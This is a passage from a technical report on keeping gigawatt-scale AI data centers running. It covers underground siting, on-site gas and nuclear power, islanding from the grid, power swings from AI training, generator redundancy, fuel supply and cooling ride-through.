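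Taiwan's Chingshan plant gives some support to Nazarenko's warning about repairs. It had four underground generating units of about 96 MW each. In 2004 a typhoon set off landslides that engulfed the plant, and reconstruction of the plant and the surrounding area did not begin until 2009. The contract to replace the turbines and generators followed in November 2011, seven years after the typhoon, according to Hitachi Review's *Energy Solutions* (2016). The landslides had damaged the whole area, so the delay was not due only to the plant being underground.

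Several countries have also run nuclear reactors in caverns. Sweden's Ågesta plant, which operated from 1964 to 1974, produced about 10 MW of electricity and heated a Stockholm suburb. France's Chooz A produced about 300 MW and ran from 1967 to 1991, with its reactor in one cavern and supporting equipment in another. Switzerland's small Lucens reactor partly melted in January 1969, but its cavern contained most of the radioactive material. The accident is a good argument for putting a reactor in rock, though mainly to protect people outside.

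Even Chooz A would supply less than a third of the power a 1 GW campus needs. Its turbines were on the surface, and a nuclear plant also has to release its waste heat there. At a typical efficiency of 33%, a plant that generates 1 GW of electricity gives off about 2 GW of heat.

The American start-up Deep Fission wants to put reactors at the bottom of boreholes about a mile deep and 30 inches wide. Each would produce 15 MW of electricity. An ordinary pressurized-water reactor needs a thick steel vessel to hold water at around 155 times atmospheric pressure, so that it stays liquid at 300°C or more. In a borehole, the weight of a mile of water supplies about the same pressure:

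pressure = 1,000 kg/m³ × 9.8 m/s² × 1,600 m ≈ 15.7 million pascals, or 155 atmospheres

Heat from the reactor would boil a separate supply of water at depth, and the steam would rise through pipes to a turbine on the surface. Generating a gigawatt would take 67 boreholes. A plant with that many small reactors could lose several and keep most of its output, but its turbines, condensers and transformers would still be above ground.

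Deep Fission broke ground at its first site, in Kansas, in December 2025. The US Department of Energy had chosen the company for a program that aimed to start at least three test reactors by 4 July 2026. Even a prototype that met that date would have had only five months to show that it worked, and a borehole reactor would need years of operation to prove dependable enough for a gigawatt campus. The company would also have to demonstrate that it could retrieve a faulty reactor from a mile down.

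### Why gas turbines need the surface

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to spin its blades. It takes in far more air than it needs to burn the fuel, partly to keep its metal parts from overheating. A large turbine without a steam cycle draws roughly 2 kilograms of air a second for each megawatt. At that rate, 1 GW of turbines would need about 2,000 kilograms, or 1,700 cubic meters, of air a second. That is 25 times the airflow calculated earlier for a transformer shelter.

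At an air speed of 10 meters per second, the intakes would need 170 square meters of openings. The exhaust leaves at about 600°C and takes up roughly three times the volume of the incoming air, so it also needs large stacks. Designers can route both flows through bends and behind walls, but the added resistance reduces output. As a rule of thumb, each extra kilopascal of pressure lost at the intake reduces output by about 1.5%.

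The turbines can sit below the surface with ducts to the outside, much as they do in a warship's engine room. This protects the most expensive machinery but leaves the plant dependent on its ducts and stacks. Diesel generators have the same limitation, because in a closed bunker they would run out of oxygen and fill the space with exhaust.

Ukraine's experience suggests that partial burial is more practical than full burial. Kyiv is building new heat-supply plants "semi-underground" with second-level protection, which should be ready around December (LB.ua, 2026). DTEK, the country's biggest private energy company, says that moving existing large power plants underground would take a very long time and might not be technically possible (Finance.ua, *Чому не можна «закопати» всі електростанції*, 2026).

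### The UAE's revised campus

Soon after Iranian missiles and drones began hitting its territory, the UAE started to reconsider a planned 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, cites six people familiar with the changes. Four of them said the project would now probably be a network of data centers across the country, some possibly underground, instead of a single ten-square-mile campus.

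Officials are also considering putting the facilities that hold the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. Much of the country is flat desert, so that would mean building in the ranges of the north and northeast. Three sources said the redesign included drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming. Another source said blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling were likely additions.

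The first phase, a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, should stay where it is, with some changes to protect it from air attacks. Its first 200 MW were due to start operating in 2026. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, told Reuters that work was going as planned and that the details were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience.

G42's answer is compatible with what the sources said, since builders can keep working on the first phase while officials redesign the other 4 GW. But all six sources spoke anonymously, and Reuters could not determine how close the government was to a final plan or what the changes would cost. The report is good evidence that the UAE is seriously considering burial, but not yet that it will bury a large AI data center.

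It also does not say that substations or power plants would go underground. The extra backup power suggests that planners expect to rely partly on duplicate power supplies, even where they bury the computers.

### How big are today's underground data centers?

Companies already run data centers in former mines, military bunkers and tunnels. The table gives approximate capacities for some of the best known. The figure for Lefdal is its planned capacity, so the capacity in use may be much smaller.

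| Data center | Setting | Capacity (MW) | Number needed for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lefdal, Norway | Former mineral mine | about 200, at full size | 5 |
| Green Mountain, Rennesøy, Norway | Former NATO ammunition store | about 25 | 40 |
| Intacture, Italy | Working mine | about 5 | 200 |
| Pionen, Sweden | Cold War bunker | about 1.5 | about 670 |

The Chinese company Tencent has also built tunnels in Guizhou for up to 300,000 servers. At 300 to 500 watts each, that many servers would use 90 to 150 MW. The largest of these sites would provide about a fifth of the power a gigawatt campus needs, and most would provide far less.

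Power supply and heat removal explain more of the gap than floor space does. A gigawatt campus has up to 830 MW of computing hardware. At 100 kW per rack, that is 8,300 racks, which would cover about 42,000 square meters if each needed 5 square meters including the aisles. Lefdal's owners have advertised about 120,000 square meters. The racks could fit in a mine that size, but the owner would have to bring in five times as much power as Lefdal plans to use and remove five times as much heat.

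Burying the halls would protect some $20 billion of servers and network equipment. Also burying the substation and the last five miles of cable would add perhaps $400 million to $800 million to the cost, on the generous assumptions above, which is a small amount to spend to keep those servers running. But a campus with its own gas turbines would still have to leave the turbines' intakes and exhausts open to the air.

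## Can a data center run without the grid?

A data center can run without the grid if its owner builds a power plant big enough for the whole load. Several of the largest new AI campuses have little choice, because a grid connection would take years. Besides having enough capacity, the plant has to handle sudden changes in demand without help from the grid, because the power used by AI training can change by a third in a fraction of a second. The plant also burns a huge amount of fuel every day, so its owner has to protect the fuel supply as well as the equipment.

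### How much power do AI campuses make themselves?

On-site generation, meaning power plants at the data center that supply it directly, was still rare at the start of 2026. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that gas plants at data centers worldwide had 2 GW of capacity in March, with about 114 GW more planned. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, expect American data centers with about 3 GW of IT power to run on their own plants by the end of the year. Their company, SemiAnalysis, counts 75 GW of firm equipment orders for AI sites. Orders are better evidence than plans of what will be built, though an owner who has ordered engines may still lack a permit or a pipeline.

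Most of these plants burn gas in turbines or piston (reciprocating) engines. Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it, so they pollute less and are easier to permit. Batteries usually support these generators.

A campus with its own power plant cannot always island, or run disconnected from the grid. Holbrook and colleagues describe a 1,000 MW data center with 250 MW of its own generation. If that site lost the grid, it would have to switch off three-quarters of its load. A site with 1,200 MW of generation could keep running if its controls could handle the change.

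| Campus | Local supply | Can it run alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate Frontier, Texas (OpenAI) | Permit for 620 gas engines, 2,582 MW | It has to, as an off-grid site |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee (xAI) | Gas turbines, now in a backup role, and 150 MW of batteries | No public evidence for the full load |
| Susquehanna, Pennsylvania (Amazon) | Two reactors next door, about 2,500 MW | No, it takes its power through the grid |
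| Sparks, Nevada (Crusoe and Redwood Materials) | 12 MW of solar panels and a large battery | Yes, most of the time |

The Texas campus is the most ambitious of the four. The state issued the latest permit on 19 November (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW...*). Holbrook and colleagues put the campus's IT power at 1.4 GW, which would mean a peak demand of about 1.7 to 2.0 GW using Epoch AI's factors. If the developer installs every engine the permit allows, the plant will have roughly 30 to 55% more capacity than the campus needs at peak. The plant has no long operating record yet, so nobody knows how reliable it will be.

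Other companies have similar plans. Google is installing 930 MW of turbines at an off-grid campus in Armstrong County, Texas, according to Holbrook and colleagues. The campus is probably part of a complex that also has wind, solar and storage, which Patel (2026) describes in *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center...*. Latitude Media reports that the developer Joule plans a Utah campus with 1.3 GW of generation, fully disconnected from the local grid.

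Off-grid projects can also face delays. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, which will serve OpenAI, replaced its planned turbines with 2.45 GW of fuel cells after trouble with its air permits. The state's supreme court then paused the permitting in August 2026, and the pipeline meant to supply the site missed its start date that month.

A nearby nuclear plant rarely allows a data center to run without the grid. Amazon's campus in Pennsylvania stands beside the Susquehanna plant, but in June 2025 the plant's owner, Talen Energy, agreed to supply up to 1,920 MW through the public grid instead of expanding a direct connection. American reactors rely on outside power for their safety systems and normally shut down if they lose the grid, so a neighboring reactor is a poor source of emergency power, even though it is a strong source of energy in normal times.

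The Nevada site is small. Its batteries can store 63 megawatt-hours (MWh), enough to supply one megawatt for 63 hours, and the grid serves as backup. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months, or about 40 hours of downtime.

### How long is the wait for a turbine?

Utility Dive reports that a large gas turbine ordered today will take about five years to arrive, and a small one 18 to 36 months. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), a Mitsubishi Power executive also puts the wait at five years and says order books are full through 2030.

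The other two big manufacturers are in much the same position. GE Vernova is taking reservations for delivery in 2031, and its backlog grew from 100 to 116 GW in one quarter (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy quoted lead times of three years or more in August (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Its executives now think high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

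Turbine makers gain from convincing customers that the shortage will last, but buyers' spending also supports the claim. One company paid 16% above the factory price, or 46% once all costs were included, to take over another's place in the queue, according to Holbrook and colleagues.

The smaller machines are easier to get. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) estimates lead times of 18 to 24 months for aeroderivative turbines, which are jet engines adapted to make electricity, and 9 to 15 months for battery systems. Engine makers are also expanding quickly. INNIO, which makes the engines for the Texas campus, expects to go from 3.5 GW of engines a year in 2025 to about 10 GW a year by 2030.

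These waits matter for protection as well as construction. The largest turbines produce around 400 MW each, so losing one could leave a campus without two-fifths of its power for five years, about twice the average wait for a large transformer. Losing one of 620 engines would make no difference, and an owner can keep several spares in a warehouse, which is hardly practical with a 400 MW turbine.

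### How does a campus leave the grid and come back?

A data center must first detect that the grid has failed. Protective relays monitor the voltage and frequency at the grid connection and must distinguish a brief dip from a lasting loss. In July 2024, a faulty surge arrester on a 230 kV line in Virginia caused six dips in quick succession. Ghosh and colleagues report that about 1,500 MW of data center load switched to on-site power. The grid was still working, but the data centers' settings triggered the switch. More tolerant settings would have kept them connected, at some risk to sensitive equipment.

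Next, the main breaker opens, usually within about a tenth of a second. If it stayed closed, the campus's generators would have to supply current to the fault and to all the other customers on the failed part of the grid.

When a data center disconnects from the grid, batteries have to carry the load until the generators are ready. Batteries supply direct current, which an inverter converts to alternating current. Most inverters are grid-following, meaning they measure the grid's voltage wave and match their output to it. Without the grid, at least one source on the campus has to create that wave. A spinning generator can do this, and so can a grid-forming inverter, which sets its own voltage and frequency.

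Ghosh and colleagues simulated a 300 MW data center with 300 MVA of grid-forming batteries as it switched from the grid to its own power. When the grid disconnected, the voltage at the 13.2 kV supply dipped to 12.9 kV and the frequency briefly reached 60.3 hertz (Hz), compared with the normal 60 Hz. Two 40 MVA turbines joined a second later and caused another small dip. The computers would probably have kept running through both disturbances.

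The simulation's results are encouraging, but its conditions were easier than real ones. It held the computing load constant and brought the turbines in after one second, although by the paper's own figures a cold start takes about ten minutes. Engines take between 30 seconds and five minutes. An owner therefore has to keep some machines running or buy enough batteries to supply the data center until they start.

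Supplying 1 GW for ten minutes takes about 167 MWh. Since large batteries normally take an hour or more to discharge, a campus that wanted the full gigawatt would probably buy about 1,000 MWh, or around 170 containers of 6 MWh each. At the $40 to $60 per kilowatt-hour in Ghosh and colleagues' paper, the batteries would cost $40 million to $60 million before inverters and installation, or at most 0.2% of the cost of a $30 billion campus.

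After the bridge, the generators' output must match the power the computers use. If they produce too much, their rotors speed up and the frequency rises, and if they produce too little, it falls. Governors correct this by changing the flow of fuel. Voltage depends more on reactive power, the current that delivers no useful energy, which the generators and inverters adjust separately.

If the plant still cannot meet demand, the controls must quickly shed load in an order the operator chose in advance. Training jobs are good candidates because they can save a checkpoint and pause. Pumps, controls and cooling for the remaining computers need to stay on.

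The island must also clear its own short circuits, which breakers detect by the surge of current. Holbrook and colleagues write that engines and turbines deliver five to ten times their rated current into a fault, but batteries and fuel cells deliver only about 1.2 to 2 times, which may be too little for ordinary protection to work. Ghosh and colleagues recommend some inverter-only islands because they hold voltage and frequency well. Such an island might still need synchronous condensers, large spinning machines that burn no fuel but supply inertia and fault current.

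Recovering from a complete shutdown requires a black start, which means restarting the power system without outside electricity. A small engine can start on compressed air or a battery, while a large turbine may need several megawatts to spin up. The first machine powers the controls, oil pumps and fuel system for the next. Operators then energize transformers one by one, because each draws a brief surge of current when switched on, and add computing load in blocks small enough for the running generators to handle.

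When the grid returns, the campus has to match the grid's voltage, frequency and phase (the timing of the voltage wave) before the breaker closes. It then moves its load to the grid gradually. Southern Company, an American utility, limits large customers to changes of 20 MW a minute on average, so moving 1 GW would take 50 minutes. The grid operator in Alberta, Canada, sets a limit of 10 MW a minute, so the same move would take 100 minutes.

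### Why are training swings harder to absorb on an island?

During training, thousands of chips compute in step, pause together to exchange results, then compute again. An NVIDIA H100 chip's power draw falls by 80% almost instantly when it starts communicating, according to *EasyRider* (2026).

In an ordinary cloud, customers' computers speed up and slow down at different times, so most of the changes in power draw cancel out. Suppose each of 8,300 racks varies by 50 kilowatts. The combined swing would be 415 MW if the racks moved in step, but only roughly 4.6 MW if their timing were random, because it would then grow with the square root of the number of racks. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports ramps of tens to hundreds of megawatts per second at AI sites and notes that spreading the same chips over hundreds of sites would restore much of the cancellation.

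A big grid absorbs such changes with inertia, the energy stored in thousands of heavy spinning rotors. In the first moments after a change in load, before any governor reacts, the frequency moves at this rate:

rate of change (Hz per second) = 60 × power imbalance ÷ (2 × inertia constant × generator capacity)

The inertia constant is the number of seconds that the energy stored in the rotors could supply the generators' full output. Three seconds is a reasonable value for illustration.

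| System | Generator capacity | Sudden drop in load | Initial change in frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island with eight 40 MVA turbines | 320 MVA | 100 MW | 3.1 Hz per second |
| Grid about the size of Texas's | 60,000 MVA | 100 MW | 0.017 Hz per second |

Turbines take 1 to 10 seconds to change their output, according to Ghosh and colleagues. On the island, the frequency could be 3 Hz too high before even a fast turbine responded. A battery reacts in about a tenth of a second, when the frequency would be only 0.3 Hz too high.

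In the same paper's simulations, eight 40 MVA turbines had enough capacity to supply a 300 MW training load, but the frequency reached 61.5 Hz. Adding two turbines reduced the swings, but they were still large enough that the paper advises against the design. Replacing most of the turbines with 200 MVA of grid-forming batteries worked much better, because the batteries handled the fast changes and the turbines handled the slow ones. An island powered by grid-forming batteries alone stayed between 59.9 and 60.25 Hz.

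The effects of repeated swings in load can also build up. A generator's speed wobbles for a while after each change in load, so a second change at the wrong moment makes the wobble larger. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) examines three common patterns of power demand, including short dips while chips synchronize and a regular square wave. These patterns are dangerous when their frequency is close to one at which the power system naturally oscillates. Each change in load also twists the shafts between turbines and generators, which can wear the shafts out early.

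Field evidence supports this as well. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reviews a year of measurements by the Virginia utility Dominion, which showed an oscillation of about 0.4 Hz from data centers, or one cycle every two and a half seconds. Engineers first mistook it for an instability in the grid. Dominion also recorded a 14.7 Hz oscillation that lasted about two hours, which the facility's owner traced to the input stage of its UPS equipment. Because power electronics can also cause oscillations, an island's designer has to test them as well as the training jobs.

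The clearest case on a small power system is xAI's Colossus 1, where Holbrook and colleagues report power swings of 10 to 20 MW several times a second. The swings wore down the turbine shafts, and xAI added 150 MW of Tesla batteries. Training swings can also push gas turbines below about half of rated load, where their low-pollution combustors stop working properly, so a campus may breach its air permit even if it never loses power.

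### Smoothing the load

Owners can smooth the load in software, in the chips, in the racks or at the power plant. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that gives the chips dummy calculations while they wait for data, so their power draw never falls far. The software is quick to install but wastes electricity, and it must be used carefully to avoid slowing the real work.

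Some newer chips can enforce a minimum power level and limit how fast their demand rises or falls. Ghosh and colleagues think this feature, combined with ordinary lithium batteries, is enough for most training sites. Those sites could then avoid supercapacitors, which react in milliseconds but which the researchers expect to take three to five years to arrive.

Storage inside the racks requires no change to the training software. *EasyRider* proposes a rack power supply that turns a sudden 80% drop in power into a gradual change over tens of seconds. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) compares similar remedies and puts a mixture of storage types between the data center and the grid. These designs are promising, but a campus that bought them would still want batteries at the plant, because a cable fault or a failed generator would also disturb the island.

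Operators also need to know how much variation in load their generators can safely handle. *Profile Screening and Frequency-Secure Operating Limit Derivation for Data Center Microgrids* (2026) offers a fast way to calculate this. The method starts with the generators' response to a single change in load, adds up the responses to a series of changes, and flags the moments when the frequency would leave its limits. An operator could run this check before pausing or restarting a large job. The method assumes that the operator controls the jobs, so it does not protect against an attacker who takes control of the computing load.

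Builders seem to accept that gas plants need a lot of storage. Liberty Energy, which supplies power to data centers, said in July 2026 that its clients' battery capacity averages half their gas capacity.

### What fails when military bases cut their own power

The best public evidence on running a site without the grid comes from the US military, which deliberately disconnects bases from it. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center, began these exercises in 2018 and has run them at 33 installations. MIT News' *Power-outage exercises strengthen the resilience of US bases* describes outages of up to 15 hours that affected more than 800,000 people in total.

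Many of the failures had ordinary causes. Old backup batteries ran down before the generators took over. Some generators stopped because nobody had serviced them or refilled their tanks. Staff at some buildings believed a generator supplied the whole building when it supplied only part. Air conditioning was often missing from the emergency circuits, so computer rooms had power but soon overheated. During one exercise, a drop in water pressure coincided with the reset of a switch and set off a fire suppression system, which filled a hangar with foam.

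In the first moments of an exercise in New Jersey, generators started at some buildings while others were silent (Stapleton, 2020, *JB McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst Pulls the Plug*). MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Identifying gaps between requirements and capabilities* concludes from work at more than 30 installations that an outage could severely degrade many military operations.

Neither the laboratory nor the military has published a failure rate. A base is also a poor model of a gigawatt campus, because it has many buildings of different ages, each with its own small generator, while a new campus has one owner and one design. But the exercises probably made the bases look better prepared than they were, because teams visited several times beforehand and fixed problems they found. None of the exercises lasted long enough to test a week of fuel deliveries.

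Congress thought the results useful enough to require at least five exercises a year from each military branch, and recently extended the law to 2032. The U.S. Army's *USACE Black Start Exercise Brings Light to Readiness* describes the program. A data center owner could copy it fairly cheaply by pausing training and disconnecting one part of the campus at a time. An off-grid campus tests its generators every day, but it may not have practiced a black start since it opened. Generators at a grid-connected campus get little testing because they sit idle for most of the year.

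### How many generators are enough?

A 1 GW campus with 50 MW generators needs 20 of them at full load. Suppose that each is available 95% of the time, with the rest going to repairs and maintenance. If they fail independently, the chance that exactly k of n generators are available is:

P(k) = [n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!)] × 0.95^k × 0.05^(n − k)

Adding the probabilities for k from 20 to n gives the share of time the plant can meet the full load.

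| Generators installed | Time at full power | Hours short per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35.8% | 5,620 |
| 21 | 71.7% | 2,480 |
| 22 | 90.5% | 830 |
| 23 | 97.4% | 226 |
| 24 | 99.4% | 52 |
| 25 | 99.88% | 11 |
| 26 | 99.98% | 2 |

Generators need much more maintenance than transformers, so the single spare that suited the campus's transformers is not enough here. Holbrook and colleagues put the average availability of the American grid at about 99.93%. By this calculation, an off-grid campus needs 26 generators, 30% more than the load requires, to exceed that.

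The owner may not need to match the grid's reliability, though. With 24 generators, about 84% of the hours when power falls short involve a shortage of just one unit, so the campus would only have to switch off 5% of its load. Some projects plan for 99% or 99.9% availability on their own and count on a later grid connection to improve it. Microsoft, by contrast, trusts the grid enough at its Fairwater site in Atlanta to do without on-site generation for its AI chips.

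An attack can stop many generators at once, so their failures can't be assumed to be independent. With 24 generators, independent failures reduce the campus's output by the equivalent of about three hours of full output a year. Suppose that once in a hundred years an attack stops the whole plant for 30 days. That adds an average of seven hours a year, more than twice the loss from independent failures, and another generator in the same row would hardly help. The money would be better spent separating the generators into groups with their own walls, controls and fuel lines, so that one event is less likely to stop them all.

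### Fuel for a gigawatt

Fuel is the easiest common cause to overlook. At 40% efficiency, a plant that supplies 1 GW consumes 2.5 GW of fuel energy:

2.5 billion joules per second × 86,400 seconds = 216 trillion joules, or 216 terajoules, a day

A cubic meter of diesel contains about 36 billion joules, and a cubic meter of natural gas about 38 million. The plant therefore burns around 6,000 cubic meters of diesel or 5.7 million cubic meters (about 200 million cubic feet) of gas a day. Holbrook and colleagues mention a contract for 150 million cubic feet a day that would run about 750 MW of engines, which is the same ratio of gas to power.

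| Supply for 1 GW | Daily use | How long it lasts without deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline gas | 5.7 million m³ | Hours at most |
| One large tank of liquefied gas (160,000 m³) | 9,500 m³ | About 17 days |
| Diesel tanks (42,000 m³) | 6,000 m³ | 7 days |
| Nuclear fuel in a reactor | About 70 kg | Up to 18 to 24 months |

A gas pipeline is cheap to use and mostly underground, which protects it from drones and storms. But it stores little gas, and the campus depends on wells, processing plants and compressors that belong to other companies. In February 2021 a winter storm froze much of this equipment in Texas, and the state's gas production fell by almost half. Some gas facilities also lost electricity, in part because utilities had cut them off to save power for other customers. Gas-fired power plants then ran short of fuel, which made the electricity shortage worse.

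An inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and NERC found that frozen equipment at power plants caused more of the failures than fuel problems did. A frozen sensing line also shut down one reactor at the South Texas nuclear plant. More than half of the generators that the state's grid operator relied on to restart the grid after a total blackout had trouble at some point during the storm. The cold disabled wind plants, gas plants and a reactor in the same week, so a mix of power sources gives less protection than it appears to unless the owner has prepared each one for the weather.

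The grid had come within minutes of a complete collapse. An off-grid campus would have avoided that risk, but it would still have competed for the same gas. A firm contract gives a customer priority over others, but it cannot make up for lost production. Holbrook and colleagues recommend a second pipeline, stored liquefied gas or generators that can burn a second fuel, depending on the site.

Diesel can run a data center for days, but relying on it for weeks is awkward. A week's supply at $0.80 per liter would cost about $34 million, roughly 0.1% of the cost of a $30 billion campus, and the owner can protect the tanks by burying them or surrounding them with earth banks. But refilling the tanks as fast as the generators empty them takes around 200 truckloads a day, or one every seven minutes. Most gas engines can't switch to diesel, so the owner has to choose dual-fuel engines from the start,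 and air permits may limit how many hours they can run on diesel.

Nuclear fuel is by far the best fuel for a data center under siege. A large reactor uses about 25 tonnes a year and holds enough for many months, so an attacker can't shut it down by closing a road or a pipeline. But American nuclear plants rely on the grid for safety, reactors change their output too slowly to follow the swings in power demand during AI training, and new ones take many years to build. Small underground reactors might eventually suit an off-grid data center better, but they are still unproven.

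### Does on-site power avoid the transformer problem?

A data center usually cannot run without the grid. Large generators produce electricity at roughly 11 to 25 kV, so a plant with a few big turbines needs generator step-up transformers to raise the voltage enough to carry a gigawatt across the campus, and more transformers to lower it near the halls. A 400 MW turbine at a typical power factor of 0.85 needs a transformer of about 470 MVA, which is larger than any of the main transformers in the earlier example and probably just as slow to replace.

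Smaller generators reduce a campus's dependence on large power transformers. Industrial Info Resources' *Behind-the-Meter Power Generation Increasingly Prevalent at U.S. Data Centers* describes a Texas plant with 21 turbines of 62 MW each and a 500 MW battery. Each turbine would need a transformer of about 73 MVA, too small to count as a large power transformer. Transformers of this size are easier to move, and the campus loses far less power if one fails.

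A data center can also run without large transformers. In the first stage of Ghosh and colleagues' design, turbines and batteries supply the data halls directly at 13.2 kV. The main transformer, which can take three to four years to arrive, is added later to prepare for a grid connection. The batteries still need small transformers because their inverters work at 480 volts. Holbrook and colleagues warn that even this smaller equipment is scarce, and that finished generators may stand idle while a campus waits for transformers and switchgear.

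A gigawatt campus could follow the same plan by splitting into separate islands, each with its own generators next to its halls. No single fault could then shut down the whole campus, but the islands could not share spare generators. If 24 generators of 50 MW were split evenly among four islands that each needed five running, all four islands would have full power at once only 87.5% of the time, compared with 99.4% for one shared system. Connecting the islands through breakers could recover most of the difference, as long as the breakers opened fast enough to keep a fault in one island from spreading to the others.

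## Can the cooling be protected?

A campus with plenty of electricity can still lose its computers within a minute or two if it can't get rid of their heat. The outdoor equipment that releases the heat is hard to armor because it needs enormous airflow. But it is easier to duplicate than a transformer yard. A gigawatt campus spreads the cooling over hundreds of fairly small machines, which manufacturers can usually replace in less than a year.

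### Carrying the heat and releasing it

A campus that draws 1 GW has to release about 1 GW of heat continuously, because its chips, pumps and power supplies all turn the electricity they use into heat. The pumps and pipes that circulate the coolant can sit behind the same walls as the computers, but the final step, heat rejection, needs a connection to the outside.

Schulz and Ye (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System*, write that coolant distribution units, which pass heat from the racks' liquid to the building's water, also provide redundancy during unplanned cooling outages. The flow a rack needs depends on how much the liquid warms on its way through:

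flow (liters per second) = heat (kW) ÷ (4.19 × temperature rise in °C)

NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* reports that coolant enters the company's newest racks at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C. With that 10-degree rise, a 130 kW rack needs around 3 liters a second. The loop is closed and circulates the same liquid for the life of the facility, so the racks need no fresh water. It also keeps out smoke, whereas outside air may have carried soot into Yandex's air-cooled halls.

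The weather limits how cold each kind of outdoor equipment can make water. A dry cooler uses fans to blow outdoor air and can cool water only to the temperature of that air. A cooling tower can cool it further because evaporation absorbs heat. Its limit is the wet-bulb temperature, which is the temperature of a wet surface in moving air and is well below the air temperature in a dry climate. A chiller can make water colder than either. It boils a refrigerant at low pressure to absorb heat from the water, then compresses the vapor so that it condenses at a higher temperature and gives off the heat. The compressor uses a lot of electricity.

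Warmer coolant can make chillers unnecessary. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) simulated cooling systems in 57 cities across 19 climate zones. In every zone, evaporative systems could run without chillers for at least 99.5% of the year if the water entered the racks at 33°C, while dry systems needed 49°C. At NVIDIA's limit of 45°C, dry coolers alone would be enough on about 77% of the world's land area. Abu Dhabi, the only city that needed higher temperatures than its zone's average, required 34°C for evaporative systems and 50°C for dry ones. Because 50°C is above NVIDIA's limit, a dry-cooled campus there would probably still need some chillers for the hottest hours.

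### How long can computers run without heat rejection?

Thermal ride-through is the time computers can keep running after heat rejection stops. If the pumps still work, the water in the loop absorbs the heat and gets steadily warmer:

time (seconds) = water (kg) × 4.19 × temperature rise (°C) ÷ heat (kW)

Suppose a 130 kW rack's share of the cooling water is 100 liters, or about 100 kg. The water warms by 20°C in 100 × 4.19 × 20 ÷ 130, or about 64 seconds, which is enough to take it from 25°C to the 45°C limit. A campus that already runs its coolant at 45°C to avoid using chillers has almost no margin, so it gets some of its energy savings by giving up ride-through time. In mild weather, it can recover part of the margin by running its coolers harder and the loop colder.

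Losing the pumps is worse, because the coolant then stops flowing past the chips. *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers* describes a 2017 test in which Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia switched off both pumps on a rack. At full load, the processors began to slow themselves down after 23 seconds with 45°C coolant and after 34 seconds with 20°C coolant. Idle processors lasted five to six minutes. Switching off only one pump cut the flow by about a third and had no effect on the computers.

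Those processors drew at most 160 watts each, far less than today's AI chips. ASHRAE, the American engineering society for heating and cooling, cites the 30-second result but warns that more powerful servers need further study. For air-cooled servers, it gives a typical response time of 5 to 10 minutes. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* puts the time for a high-power chip at under a second, though Vertiv sells the backup power it recommends. A rough calculation gives about five seconds, because a 1,000-watt chip on half a kilogram of copper warms by about 5°C a second, and processors in the 2017 test slowed down at 26°C above their normal operating temperature.

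Batteries can make this problem worse if they power the computers but not the pumps, because the chips keep producing heat after the coolant stops. Alkharabsheh and colleagues recommend putting the pumps on batteries too. Many AI training sites have no batteries for their computers, so in a blackout the chips and pumps stop together and little more heat builds up. For those sites, a failure that stops the cooling but leaves the power on is more dangerous than a blackout.

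### Why overheating need not destroy the chips

Processors measure their own temperature. When one gets too hot, it first lowers its clock speed, called throttling, to reduce its power use and heat. If the temperature keeps rising, the chip switches itself off. Operators can also stop jobs or cut power to a whole row before the chips reach that point. A training run then loses the work done since its last checkpoint, but the hardware survives.

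In the 2017 experiment, the processors throttled at 87°C and returned to normal when the pumps restarted. Moving the work off a server kept its chips at a safe temperature with no coolant flow, which is useful if the operator can do it quickly enough.

Automatic shutdown does not remove all the risk. Vertiv points out that memory, power regulators and storage may lack the protection that the main chips have. In its 2024 guidelines, ASHRAE called the loss of cooling potentially "catastrophic" for very powerful chips and listed hardware damage as one of its two main concerns, according to Data Center Dynamics' *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory*. ASHRAE recommended more thermal inertia, backup cooling that is already running, and plans to move work elsewhere before the chips throttle. Repeated overheating may also shorten the life of equipment.

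### The CME outage and other cooling failures

The best-documented recent cooling failure stopped trading at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, in November 2025. CME rents space in a CyrusOne data center near Chicago. The day before Thanksgiving, staff and contractors preparing the cooling towers for freezing weather did not follow the standard procedure for draining them, and the cooling system became overloaded. Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) reports that, according to CME, the first repair attempts made the problem worse and eventually caused several chillers to fail.

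The problem developed slowly. CyrusOne first warned its customers at 4:19 a.m. local time on 27 November, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). Trading stopped more than 16 hours later, at 8:41 p.m., and did not resume for over 10 hours. *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reports that the halls passed 38°C despite frigid weather outside. CyrusOne restarted some chillers at limited capacity and brought in temporary cooling equipment. CME had a backup site near New York but decided not to use it because it expected a short outage.

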